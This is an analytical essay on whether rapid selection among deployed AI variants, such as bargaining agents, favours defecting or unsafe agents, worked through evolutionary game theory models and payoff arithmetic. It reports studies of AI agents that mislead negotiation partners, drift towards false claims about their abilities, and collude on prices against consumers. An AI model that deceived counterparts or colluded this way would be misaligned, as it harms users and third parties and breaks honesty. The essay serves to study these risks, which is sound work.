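# Fast selection among deployed AI variants: whether it favours unsafe agents even where cooperation is the only equilibrium

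## The question and the ideas it rests on

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members play games with one another and become more or less common according to their results. John Maynard Smith brought game theory into biology from economics, and researchers have since used evolutionary game theory to study how cooperation arises among animals and people. In most of its models, selection acts slowly, after every member has had many encounters. In some models where selection acts after only a few encounters, players who take advantage of their partners spread through the population even though cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. It is an open question whether the same can happen among AI systems in use, when developers and users choose between versions faster than safety testing can respond.

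Suppose 1,000 small traders buy from and sell to one another on an online marketplace, each using a bargaining agent, an AI system that negotiates prices by exchanging messages and offers with other agents. The marketplace supplies two versions of the agent. One describes its trader's costs and limits truthfully, and the other hints at costs that do not exist. Each week the traders check their earnings, and some switch versions. A safety test that would expose the misleading version will not produce results for six weeks. By then the traders may have abandoned that version, or nearly all of them may be using it. The outcome depends on how much a misleading agent earns against an honest one and against another misleading one, and on how many bargains inform each decision to switch.

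The marketplace is invented, but agents of both kinds exist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents acting for 69 of the company's employees haggled over the employees' belongings for a week and closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides an example of the misleading kind. The researchers trained a small open model to bargain, with its own profit as the only reward. Training it as a seller moved prices in its favour by roughly a third to a half of the gap between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay. It also lowered the honesty score that a second AI model, acting as judge, gave the seller. The researchers note that honesty and lying are metaphors here; the scores concern the content of messages. Misleading a partner does not guarantee profit, however. Five off-the-shelf models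 in the same study made misleading claims when they knew more than their partner, yet the better-informed side tended to get the smaller share.

A *variant* is a version of an AI system that someone can keep, copy or drop. It can be a checkpoint (a saved state of a model), a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) or a configured agent. A *selection event* occurs when people or automatic rules copy or adopt some variants and replace others based on their results so far. Whoever chooses has to be able to see those results. In Project Deal, people whose agent ran on the weaker of two models got worse prices, yet they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Users in that position have little reason to switch.

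### Payoffs and equilibria

A payoff is a number for how well a player does in one encounter. In economics it represents what the player values, in biology it represents reproductive success, and for a variant it represents whatever wins adopters, such as profit. In the simplest games, two players each choose to *cooperate* or *defect*, so four payoffs, written a, b, c and d, describe the whole game. The Harmony figures below come from *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez), and the Prisoner's Dilemma figures come from a later review, *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009).

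| Own move | Partner's move | Own payoff | Harmony game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | a | 1 | 3 |
| cooperate | defect | b | 0.25 | 0 |
| defect | cooperate | c | 0.75 | 5 |
| defect | defect | d | 0.01 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who each choose the better move get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player can gain by changing only their own move.

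The Harmony game has the opposite structure, with a greater than c and b greater than d. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0.75; against a defector, cooperating earns 0.25 and defecting earns 0.01. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium and gives both players the highest possible payoff, so there is no dilemma.

In the marketplace, these payoffs might come from a trade in which two honest agents quickly find a good bargain and earn 1 each. A misleading agent paired with an honest one spoils part of the bargain but takes most of what is left, earning 0.75 to its partner's 0.25. Two misleading agents almost never agree. The misleading agent would have earned 1 by being honest with its honest partner, but it still earns three times as much as that partner. Its *relative payoff*, its earnings minus its partner's in the same encounter, is +0.5. A trader who compares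 the two versions over many bargains with all sorts of partners will therefore prefer the honest one, while a trader who sees only a single bargain between them will prefer the misleading one.

### From payoffs to populations

The *replicator dynamics* is the usual equation for predicting from payoffs how a population will change. Under it, a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the population's average. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, describe the process behind it in two stages. All individuals first play and collect payoffs, then compete to reproduce, and those with higher payoffs succeed more often. Reproduction can equally mean that people imitate whoever is doing well, which is close to what a trader does when switching to a rival's agent.

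With two strategies the equation is short. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let f_C and f_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

In the Harmony example, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so its average payoff is f_C = x + 0.25(1 − x). A defector's average payoff is f_D = 0.75x + 0.01(1 − x). The difference, f_C − f_D, is 0.24 + 0.01x, which is positive for every x. Even if only one agent in ten cooperates, cooperators average 0.325 and defectors 0.084. Any population that contains some cooperators therefore moves towards full cooperation. In a finite population, chance also matters, and one strategy eventually takes over completely, which is called *fixation*.

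The *selective advantage* of one type over another, σ, measures the speed of such a change. It is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds between them grows per selection round, where the odds are the ratio of the first type's numbers to the second's. A negative σ means that the first type is declining relative to the second. Under the replicator equation, with time counted in selection rounds, σ for cooperators is f_C − f_D, or about 0.24 in the Harmony example.

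The 2009 review by Roca and colleagues lists four assumptions behind the equation. The population is infinitely large. Individuals meet at random or play against everyone, so each strategy earns its average payoff over the current population. No new strategies arise by mutation, and growth is linear in the difference between payoffs. Deployed AI variants break several of these assumptions (there are finitely many variants, and developers keep making new ones), but the second is the one that matters for fast selection. It means that every strategy has met a representative sample of partners before any agent reproduces. The averages of 0.325 and 0.084 are what agents earn over such a sample. If selection comes after one encounter, only two agents have a result, and the averages don't describe what either of them earned.

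### Three clocks and two ratios

Selection is fast only relative to another rate, and the question about AI variants involves three rates. The interaction clock ticks each time two agents meet, the selection clock at each selection event, and the evaluation clock at each *safety evaluation*. A safety evaluation tests a variant for dangerous behaviour and can lead to the variant being blocked, withdrawn or changed.

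The first ratio, *interactions per selection event* (s), is the number of pairwise encounters in the whole population between two selection events. In the theory, selection is fast when s is small. The second ratio, *selection rounds per evaluation* (G), is the number of selection events between two safety evaluations. When G is large, evaluation falls behind selection.

The theory of fast selection concerns only s. In Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez's model (*The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation*), s random pairs play, one individual then reproduces with probability proportional to its payoff, and all payoffs return to zero before the next round. When s is small, defectors take over the Harmony game from almost any starting mix. The model includes no testing, so G has no counterpart in it. The worry that safety testing is too slow concerns G, and it would be just as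 serious if s were in the millions.

It is easy to merge the two because speeding up selection while everything else stays the same lowers s and raises G by the same factor, since s times G is the number of encounters between two evaluations. Suppose the 1,000 traders' agents attempt 336,000 bargains a week. With weekly switching, s is 336,000, and each agent has had 672 encounters on average before its trader decides. With an evaluation every six weeks, G is 6. If the marketplace instead reassigns agents automatically every hour, s falls to 2,000, or four encounters per agent, and G rises to 1,008.

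The number of bargains may also rise, however, because AI agents can interact much faster than people do. If it grows 168-fold along with the switching, s is back at 336,000 while G is still 1,008. Selection in that marketplace is very fast in calendar time but very slow as measured by s, so the theory of fast selection gives no reason to expect defectors to win there. Conversely, a firm that changes its agent once a quarter, based on one negotiation with a rival's agent, selects slowly in calendar time even though its s is 1.

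The two ratios also have different effects. The number of encounters before each choice can affect which type is gaining, and so the sign of σ. The interval between evaluations affects how long that gain continues unchecked. If σ stays constant, the odds multiply by e^(σG) before the next test. A large G does damage only if unsafe variants already have a positive σ, whatever the cause. If safe variants are gaining, a delay gives them time to displace the unsafe ones.

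No published experiment appears to vary s among AI agents. Applying the model's result to deployed variants is therefore an inference, and whether it holds depends on how closely real adoption resembles the model.

### Defecting and being unsafe

A defector makes a particular move in a particular game, at its partner's expense. The game's four payoffs cover only the two players. An *unsafe* agent harms or endangers someone, who may be the user it acts for or a third party, whose losses appear in none of the payoffs.

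Cooperation can be harmful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines *collusion* as cooperation between AI systems where people do not want them to cooperate, as in a market. Its example is German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, probably because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. Not undercutting counts as cooperation in the game between the stations, but motorists paid more as a result. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) raises the same concern about anyone outside a cooperating group, for example when criminals cooperate. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) goes further and defines harm independently of the agents' own payoffs, leaving the platform's operator to decide what counts as harmful.

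Plenty of defecting, on the other hand, is harmless from a safety point of view. One participant in Project Deal asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Such an agent may cost its partner a few dollars, but no sensible evaluation would withdraw it. (Aggressive instructions turned out to make no statistically significant difference to prices.)

Sometimes the partner in the game is also the person a safety test ought to protect. One of the sellers trained by Miceli-Barone and colleagues pushed the average price above the most the buyer was willing to pay, so the buyer lost money. In other experiments the injured party is outside the contest. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after seeing how they had done. The agents drifted towards false claims about their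 abilities. A bidder's payoff depends on winning the contract and does not include what the client loses by hiring an unfit contractor.

Harm can arise even when the agents play no game with each other. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) kept populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic problems, removed those that went bankrupt and replaced them with altered copies of successful ones. In a market that charged agents for the length of their output but not for mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds, because short answers cost less and were usually wrong. The agents never met, so s was zero throughout and none defected against anyone.

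A result about defectors therefore applies to unsafe agents only if the unsafe conduct is itself the defecting move in the game that decides adoption, or tends to accompany that move. This condition may hold for misleading bargainers, but it fails for colluding price-setters, and selection for defectors would work against them.

### Where opinion divides

Roca and colleagues argue that the pace of selection can by itself change which strategy wins. Hauert and Miękisz focus instead on whether the individuals that compete to reproduce also play against each other. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition among companies and militaries to favour selfish AI agents. Pilgrim and colleagues emphasise what a market pays for, which can also change traits that nobody priced. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry treat AI systems that can evolve as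 a distinct class of risk. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which humans control the process, from open "ecosystem" settings. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks they overstate how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

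## The case that fast selection favours defectors

Roca and colleagues published their model in 2006 and reviewed it at length in 2009. The usual assumption of slow selection fits most of biology, although experiments have found exceptions, such as under heavy predation or in captive breeding, where a new trait spreads within a few generations. The assumption fits culture less well because people can take up a habit after seeing it succeed once or twice, which brings the pace of selection much closer to that of interaction.

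To find out what difference this makes, they built a model in which s, the number of encounters between selection events, can take any value. A population has N agents, and each agent's move is fixed. One cycle goes as follows.

1. Two agents, picked at random, play the game and collect their payoffs. This happens s times, with a new random pair each time.
2. One agent reproduces. Each agent's chance of being that one is its own payoff divided by the total that all agents have collected.
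3. The copy takes the place of an agent picked at random, with the same chance for everyone.
4. All payoffs return to zero, and the next cycle begins.

Steps 2 and 3 come from the Moran process, a standard model in biology of a fixed-size population whose members reproduce and die one at a time. Each cycle adds or removes at most one cooperator, and no new types appear, so the number of cooperators rises and falls until only one type is left.

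In the marketplace of bargaining agents, the same cycle would run for s bargains. The marketplace would then pick one agent with probability proportional to its profit in those bargains, give a copy of it to a randomly chosen trader, and reset all profits to zero. An agent that had not bargained during the cycle would have no profit, so it could not be copied.

### One encounter per selection event

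When s is 1, a single pair plays and everybody else has a payoff of zero, so one of the two players is certain to reproduce. If both use the same strategy, the copy uses it too, whatever their payoff. The size of a therefore has no effect when two cooperators meet, and two defectors in the Harmony example produce another defector even though they earn only 0.01 each. Payoffs matter only when a cooperator meets a defector. The cooperator then earns b and the defector earns c, so the cooperator reproduces with probability b/(b + c), which in the Harmony example is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25.

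Suppose the population is large and half of it cooperates.

| Pair that plays | Probability of this pair | Chance that a cooperator reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| two cooperators | 0.25 | 1 |
| one of each | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| two defectors | 0.25 | 0 |

Overall, a cooperator reproduces with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The agent that drops out is a cooperator with probability 0.5. The number of cooperators therefore falls by one in about 31% of cycles, rises by one in about 19%, and stays the same in the other half.

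When s is very large, every type earns its average payoff, which at equal shares is 0.625 for cooperators and 0.38 for defectors. A cooperator then reproduces with probability 0.625/(0.625 + 0.38), or about 0.62. Only the number of encounters has changed, but cooperators now gain instead of losing.

The calculation works for any mix. If x is the share of cooperators in a large population, a cooperator reproduces with probability x² + 2x(1 − x)b/(b + c) when s is 1. Cooperators tend to gain when this exceeds x, the probability that the agent dropping out is a cooperator. The difference between the two is

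x(1 − x)(b − c)/(b + c).

This has the same form as the replicator equation, but with a constant, (b − c)/(b + c), in place of the difference in average payoffs. Only the constant's sign affects the direction of change. If c is greater than b, defectors gain at every mix, and a and d have no effect. Roca and colleagues derive the same condition for a population of any size. Hauert and Miękisz also end up comparing b with c, but they do so by letting each agent play only the rival it competes with.

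The payoffs a and d drop out because the two partners in an encounter are each other's only rivals for reproduction in that cycle. When two defectors meet, both do badly, but one of them reproduces anyway. When two cooperators meet, both do very well, but they gain nothing relative to the rest of the population, which had no chance to reproduce in that cycle. Cooperation is advantageous in the Harmony game because a cooperator does better than a defector *facing the same partner*. With one encounter per selection event, selection compares only the two partners with each other, so this advantage has no effect, and a defector comes out ahead of a cooperator whenever its relative payoff, c − b, is positive.

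Not every Harmony game meets that condition. If a is 1, d is 0, and b and c lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the game is always a Harmony game, since a is greater than c and b is greater than d. In half of these games c is greater than b, and defectors win at s = 1. In the other half, cooperators win at every speed. These are shares of the possible payoffs, not estimates of how often each kind of game occurs in practice. The published abstract of the 2007 paper states without qualification that in Harmony "rapid selection leads to dominance of defectors", but the paper defines Harmony by the order a > c > b > d, which excludes games where a cooperator does at least as well as a defector it meets.

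### How likely a takeover is

A tendency to gain does not guarantee a takeover, because in a finite population a type can die out by bad luck while it is still rare. For s = 1 the review by Roca and colleagues gives an exact formula for the probability that a population starting with n cooperators ends up with nothing else. Write D for c − b and S for c + b. The probability is R_n/R_N, where

R_n = ∏ [S(N − 1) + Dj] / [S(N − 1) − D(N + 1 − j)] − 1,

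and the product runs over j from 1 to n. (If b and c are equal, the probability is simply n/N.)

In the Harmony example, D is 0.5 and S is 1. A population of 100 that starts with 95 cooperators and 5 defectors reaches full cooperation only about 12% of the time; otherwise, the defectors' descendants take over. The chance of full cooperation falls to about 1.5% with ten defectors at the start, and to below one in a billion with fifty.

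Even a single defector among 99 cooperators takes over about 34% of the time. A type with no advantage or disadvantage would take over 1% of the time, since each of the 100 agents would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population. If selection were very slow, the lone defector's chance would be less than one in a trillion.

For large populations, the formula for the chance of full cooperation simplifies to roughly (1 + D/S) raised to the power −m, where m is the initial number of defectors. Here 1 + D/S is 1.5, so each additional defector cuts the chance by about a third. The chance depends on the number of defectors and hardly at all on their share of the population. Five defectors among a million agents lower it about as much as five among a hundred, which is why Roca and colleagues find that larger populations don't protect cooperators.

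Defectors take over gradually because each selection event replaces only one agent. The selective advantage σ of cooperators is (b − c)/(b + c) divided by N, or −0.005 per selection event in a population of 100. At that rate, when defectors take over, they need about 1,200 selection events to grow from 5% to 95% of the population. With one encounter per event, each agent has played about 24 times by then. These encounters produce plenty of evidence that cooperating is advantageous, but the model discards it after each one.

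### How many encounters it takes to reverse the result

With two encounters per selection event (s = 2), the payoffs a and d begin to affect selection, because a pair of cooperators may now play in the same cycle as a pair of defectors. The cooperators then collect 2 between them and the defectors 0.02, so a cooperator reproduces with probability 0.99. At s = 1, the two pairs would have played in separate cycles, and each type would have reproduced once.

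The table shows how the cooperator's chance of reproducing in the Harmony example changes with s, again in a large population split equally. The values for s above 1 are new calculations from the model's formula. Cooperators gain when the chance is above 0.5.

| Encounters per selection event (s) | Chance that a cooperator reproduces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.545 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
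| very large | 0.62 |

This agrees with the takeover probabilities that Roca and colleagues computed for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. In all three, the result reverses at s = 2 or 3, and by s = 10 it is almost the same as under the replicator dynamics. Ten encounters in a population of 1,000 involve at most 2% of the agents, so cooperators can win even though nearly every agent has played no games since the last selection event.

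It may seem odd that the size of the population makes no difference. A short derivation, which is not in the papers but follows from their model, explains it. Consider one defector in a large population of cooperators. It takes part in one of the s encounters with probability 2s/N. If it does, it earns c, its partner earns b, and each of the other s − 1 pairs earns 2a. Its chance of reproducing in a cycle is therefore (2s/N) × c/(b + c + 2(s − 1)a), and its chance of dropping out is 1/N. N cancels when the two are compared. Provided a is greater than c, the defector tends to spread as long as

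s < (2a − b − c) / (2(a − c)).

For the Harmony example the limit is exactly 2. Roca and colleagues studied a second Harmony game, with a = 11, b = 2, c = 10 and d = 1, where the limit is 5. Their computed curves accordingly show cooperators doing much better once s is around 10.

The limit can be high when a − c, which is in the denominator, is small. This is the amount a defector loses by not cooperating with a cooperator. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0.99, a rare defector keeps spreading up to an s of 38. Roca and colleagues mention that suitable payoffs can extend the effect to values of s comparable to the population size. So the number of encounters that counts as "a few" depends on the payoffs. As selection slows down, defectors last longest where defecting greatly reduces the partner's payoff and barely reduces the defector's own.

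### Other games

Roca and colleagues studied all twelve distinct types of symmetric two-player, two-move game. In each, fast selection favoured the move that earns more when a player of one meets a player of the other. In the usual games about cooperation, that move is defection.

The Stag Hunt is a game with two equilibria. Two hunters can catch a stag if both cooperate, but either can abandon the hunt and catch a hare alone, so the best choice is to do whatever the other does. In Roca and colleagues' example (a = 1, b = 0.01, c = 0.8, d = 0.2), slow selection leads to full cooperation if cooperators start with more than about 49% of the population, and to full defection otherwise. As s falls, cooperators need a larger starting share to take over, and at s = 1 almost any starting mix ends in defection. The effect also persists at much higher values of s than in Harmony, disappearing only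 at about s = 100 in a population of 100. The match with the population size seems to be a coincidence, because Roca and colleagues found the shift to be practically independent of N. More likely, the effect persists because cooperators and defectors have almost the same average payoff near the 49% mark, so even a slight bias against cooperators can change the outcome.

That bias is easy to see in a second Stag Hunt from the 2007 paper by Roca and colleagues, with payoffs a = 6, b = 1, c = 5 and d = 2. When the two types are equally common, both earn 3.5 on average, and with slow selection each is about equally likely to take over. With fast selection, defectors nearly always take over. Pairs of the same type favour neither side, but when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns one fifth as much and so reproduces one time in six.

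In the *Snowdrift* game, unlike in Harmony, a defector who meets a cooperator earns more than a cooperator who meets another cooperator. Cooperating is still the better reply to a defector, so neither type can drive out the other under slow selection. With a = 1, b = 0.2, c = 1.8 and d = 0.01, the population stays near 19% cooperators for a very long time. At s = 10 the mixture persists with fewer cooperators, and at s = 5 it no longer forms, so the population drifts to full defection.

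In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors win at any speed of selection, and fast selection increases their advantage. With the payoffs from the 2007 paper (a = 1, b = 0, c = 1.2, d = 0.1), when cooperators and defectors are equally common, a cooperator reproduces with probability 0.43 under very slow selection and 0.25 at s = 1.

Fast selection does not favour the less generous player in every model. In the Ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of a sum of money, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer, so a proposer should offer next to nothing. The review by Roca and colleagues describes simulations with 1,000 agents, each of which had a minimum share that it would accept and offered that same share to others. After every s games, a copy of the richest agent replaced the poorest, sometimes with a slightly different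 minimum. Even when all agents started at the lowest possible minimum, the average rose to around 40%, close to what people offer in experiments. An earlier model by Page and Nowak, with slow selection, also produced fair offers, but only if agents had to offer what they would themselves accept. Without that restriction, offers and minimums both fell almost to zero under slow selection but stayed high under fast selection. The fast-selection simulations don't contradict the result for Harmony, because they used a different selection rule (the richest agent always reproduced, and earnings were not wiped after each cycle). But they show that the link between fast selection and selfishness depends on the game and the selection rule.

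Economists reached a similar conclusion about games with two equilibria. In a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo, which the review also discusses, every player meets one partner before selection acts, and the population settles on the equilibrium with the higher payoff. Miękisz later showed that the outcome depends on population size and on how often new strategies appear.

### When agents can reproduce without playing

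One objection to the model is that almost no agents play when s is small. With 100 agents and one encounter, 98 agents have no chance of reproducing, and this reduction of the effective population to two may be enough to produce the result. Roca and colleagues tested this objection by adding a *baseline fitness*, a contribution to each agent's chance of reproducing that does not depend on the game. In social settings, it could represent fashion or media influence. For an AI variant, it could represent the adopters who choose it for its price or because it is the default.

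The parameter f_b sets the size of the baseline: each agent receives sf_b/N per cycle on top of what it earns. At f_b = 1, the baseline and the game contribute roughly equal amounts. In the 2006 letter by Roca and colleagues, which tested the Stag Hunt, a baseline of 0.1 changed very little. At 1, the disadvantage to cooperators was smaller but still clear, and from about 10 upwards selection was almost random. The review by Roca and colleagues adds results for the Harmony game and concludes that the findings are qualitatively the same, and that even the slight effects of the game that remain at very large baselines follow the same pattern.

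For the Harmony game at s = 1, a direct calculation supports that conclusion only for small baselines. The numbers in this paragraph and the next two are new arithmetic from the model's definitions, not results from the papers. In a large population split equally between cooperators and defectors, with f_b = 0.1, a cooperator reproduces with probability 0.976 if two cooperators played, 0.273 if the pair was mixed, and 0.417 if two defectors played. The last probability is zero without a baseline. It rises so much because two defectors earn only 0.02 between them, less than the baseline of the agents who sat out. Weighted by how often each pair occurs, the cooperator's chance is 0.485, up from 0.375 without a baseline but still below one half. With f_b = 1 it is 0.518, so cooperators gain.

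At f_b = 1, a rare defector in a population of cooperators still reproduces about 8% more often than it drops out. Cooperators also increase when rare, so a large population settles at a mixture with about 73% cooperators. At f_b = 0.1, the mixture has about 41% cooperators. In a population of 100, one type eventually takes over in both cases. Starting from equal shares, the population ends in full defection roughly 99% of the time at f_b = 0.1, and in full cooperation more than 99% of the time at f_b = 1. Once f_b exceeds a(c − b)/(a − c), which is 2 in this example, defectors decline even when rare.

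Defectors thus still take over in this game when the baseline is small, but not when it is as large as the game's own contribution to payoffs. A weaker pattern holds at baselines of 0.1, 1 and 10: cooperators at equal shares do worse at s = 1 than under very slow selection. This may be the pattern the review describes. The effect fades because an agent's chance of reproducing depends on its payoff as a share of everything collected in the cycle. Without a baseline, a payoff of 0.01 can be half of the total and so count as much as a payoff of 1. A large baseline keeps the total nearly constant, so each payoff counts in proportion to its size and average payoffs decide the outcome again. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, whose work the review cites, likewise found that random variation in payoffs weakens selection.

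### How far the result extends

Roca and colleagues name social and cultural evolution as the main application and use biological terms only for convenience. They suggest that people could make selection the faster process in laboratories or other settings they control. None of this concerns AI, and they warn that generalising from one model without checking the details is "very risky in this field of research".

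Anyone who applies the result to AI variants therefore takes on the model's assumptions. Someone, or some automatic rule, would have to choose what to copy on the strength of a handful of encounters, disregard earlier results, and give little weight to anything outside the game. The variants' payoffs would also have to be such that the defector outdoes its partner. A marketplace that copied the winner of each bargain would come close to these conditions. One that kept a running average of each version's profits would not, even if it updated the agents after every bargain, because the average would soon cover a wide sample of partners. (How many interactions really precede a choice between AI variants is a question of fact that the model can't settle.)

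The strategies available to agents also matter. In Roca and colleagues' model, agents make the same move every time. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, gave agents strategies that respond to earlier rounds with the same partner. Each agent picks one partner and plays the game with it repeatedly. The agent then either tries a random new strategy or compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population. The better that member has done, the more likely the agent is to adopt its strategy. In populations of 1,000 with frequent new strategies, agents that remember the last two rounds reached the highest possible payoff in nearly every game tested, across the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Harmony. Raising the number of partners each agent picks from 1 to 100 made essentially no difference.

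An agent in these simulations has on average only two partners before it may change its strategy, one that it picks and one that picks it. But 1,000 agents who pick one partner each produce 1,000 encounters per selection event, a hundred times the number at which the Harmony example already behaves as it does under slow selection. Each encounter is also long enough for an agent to answer defection with defection, so a defector can't count on earning c from a cooperator in every round. Nowak's result therefore doesn't contradict the calculation for s = 1. It does show that agents can learn to cooperate after meeting very few partners, provided that they meet the same partner repeatedly and that the population as a whole has many encounters before selection acts.

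Other work on repeated games suggests that limited information makes cooperative strategies less generous, meaning that they forgive a partner's defection less often. Nowak cites a study by Glynatsi and colleagues in which individuals judge strategies by their most recent interactions instead of their average payoffs. Cooperation still evolves, but if only the last interaction counts, the strategies forgive at most half the time, however large the benefit of cooperation is compared with its cost. This limit doesn't apply when individuals judge strategies by average payoffs.

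## The case that the method of comparison matters, not speed alone

In Roca and colleagues' model, where only agents that have just played can reproduce, having few encounters always goes together with competing against one's own partner. The result at s = 1 therefore does not show which of them turns selection against cooperators. Hauert and Miękisz separated the two. In their model an agent, here the chooser, looks at the average payoff of one rival and takes over the rival's strategy with probability

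1/2 + (ω/2) × (rival's payoff − chooser's payoff),

where ω sets how much payoffs influence the choice. Both agents have had k encounters. Hauert and Miękisz compare the case where those encounters were all with other members of the population and the case where one of them was between the chooser and the rival.

### Rivals who have not met

If both agents draw their k partners at random from a large population, the population changes in the same way for every k, because a cooperator's expected payoff is f_C whether it has had one encounter or a thousand. With few encounters, individual payoffs vary more, but the variation averages out across a large population, so the replicator equation still holds.

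The Harmony example shows this for k = 1. Suppose half the population cooperates, and a cooperator and a defector have each played once, with somebody else.

| Cooperator's partner | Defector's partner | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Cooperator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | cooperator | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| cooperator | defector | 1 | 0.01 | +0.99 |
| defector | cooperator | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
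| defector | defector | 0.25 | 0.01 | +0.24 |

The four cases are equally likely, and the average lead is 0.245, which equals the difference in average payoffs under very slow selection. But if the two agents have played each other, the cooperator must have met a defector and the defector a cooperator, so only the case with a lead of −0.50 can occur. Because each agent has had one encounter either way, the number of encounters cannot explain the reversal.

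*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives a more general argument. Each agent plays one game with a random partner. A random agent then compares its payoff with that of another random agent and, if the other earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. An earlier proof assumed that agents average their payoffs over games with the whole population and sometimes copy someone who did worse. Fontanari drops both assumptions and still arrives at the replicator equation as the population grows. The proof, which the paper describes as non-rigorous, relies on the fact that two agents picked at random from a large population have almost certainly not played each other.

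Fontanari's result also requires the probability of copying to be proportional to the payoff gap. Under other rules the replicator equation no longer holds, so a different strategy could win in some games. In a Harmony game, the winner stays the same under any rule that gives a bigger lead at least as much weight as a smaller one and treats leads and deficits alike. This follows from the payoff table and is not in the paper. A cooperator earns more than a defector whenever both have met the same kind of partner. The two cases in which they met different kinds are equally likely at every mix. The cooperator's lead when it met a cooperator and the defector met a defector, a − d, is always larger than its deficit in the reverse case, c − b. So the honest version of the bargaining agent gains even if traders copy whichever stranger earned more in a single bargain, however small the difference.

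Woelfing and Traulsen (2009), in *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment*, analysed populations in which each payoff comes from a single interaction. Under weak selection, where payoffs only slightly change an agent's chance of reproducing, the results matched those of the usual model, in which every agent interacts with the whole population. Under strong selection, the fixation probabilities differed. The likely reason is that weak selection makes the chance of reproducing nearly proportional to payoff, so only average payoffs matter, whereas strong selection can give a rare high payoff more or less influence than its share of the average.

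In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) found that selection weakens when the number of interactions varies at random from agent to agent. In Hauert and Miękisz's equation, weaker selection (a smaller ω) slows change without altering its direction. Noisy results should therefore delay the victory of cooperators in a Harmony game and make it depend more on chance, a much milder effect than reversing it.

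The simulations by Nowak, in which cooperators did well with only about two partners per agent, fit this account. The copying rule there was not proportional to the payoff gap, but with 1,000 agents and a randomly chosen rival, the chance that the rival was one of an agent's partners was about 1 in 500. (Repetition also helped cooperators, so these simulations do not isolate the effect.)

### Rivals who have met

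Now let one of the k encounters be between the chooser and the rival, and the other k − 1 with random partners. For a cooperator compared with a defector, Hauert and Miękisz's formula gives average payoffs of

F_C = [(k − 1)f_C + b]/k and F_D = [(k − 1)f_D + c]/k.

The cooperator's lead is therefore

F_C − F_D = [(k − 1)(f_C − f_D) − (c − b)]/k.

In a Harmony game, encounters with other partners favour the cooperator because f_C is greater than f_D. The encounter between the two rivals favours the defector whenever c is greater than b, but it counts for less as k grows.

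In the Harmony example, f_C − f_D is 0.24 + 0.01x and c − b is 0.5. When cooperators and defectors have equal shares, the lead is as follows.

| Encounters per agent (k) | Cooperator's lead if the rivals have met | Cooperator's lead if they have not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 | 0.245 |
| 2 | −0.128 | 0.245 |
| 3 | −0.003 | 0.245 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.245 |

The sign changes between k = 3 and k = 4 at every mix of cooperators and defectors, not only at equal shares. For k = 3 the numerator of the formula is −0.02(1 − x), which is negative as long as any defectors exist. For k = 4 it is 0.22 + 0.03x, which is always positive. Cooperation therefore declines when k is 3 or less and spreads when k is 4 or more, although the decline at k = 3 is so slow that chance would dominate except in very large populations.

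Even these small values of k correspond to many encounters across the population. Hauert and Miękisz show that the same mixtures result from a random-matching model, in which every agent plays k random partners and the chooser then compares itself with one of them. If 1,000 agents have three partners each, 1,500 encounters take place before anybody chooses, and defectors still gain. If choosers compare themselves with strangers instead, 500 encounters (one per agent) are enough for cooperators to gain. Since cooperators can lose when s is 1,500 and gain when s is 500, s alone does not determine the outcome.

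In Roca and colleagues' model, s matters so much because raising it dilutes the competition between partners, just as raising k does in Hauert and Miękisz's formula. After s encounters in a large population, about 2s agents have payoffs and can reproduce. Each of them has 2s − 1 rivals, including its own partner. The partner is the only rival at s = 1, one of three at s = 2, one of five at s = 3, and one of nineteen at s = 10.

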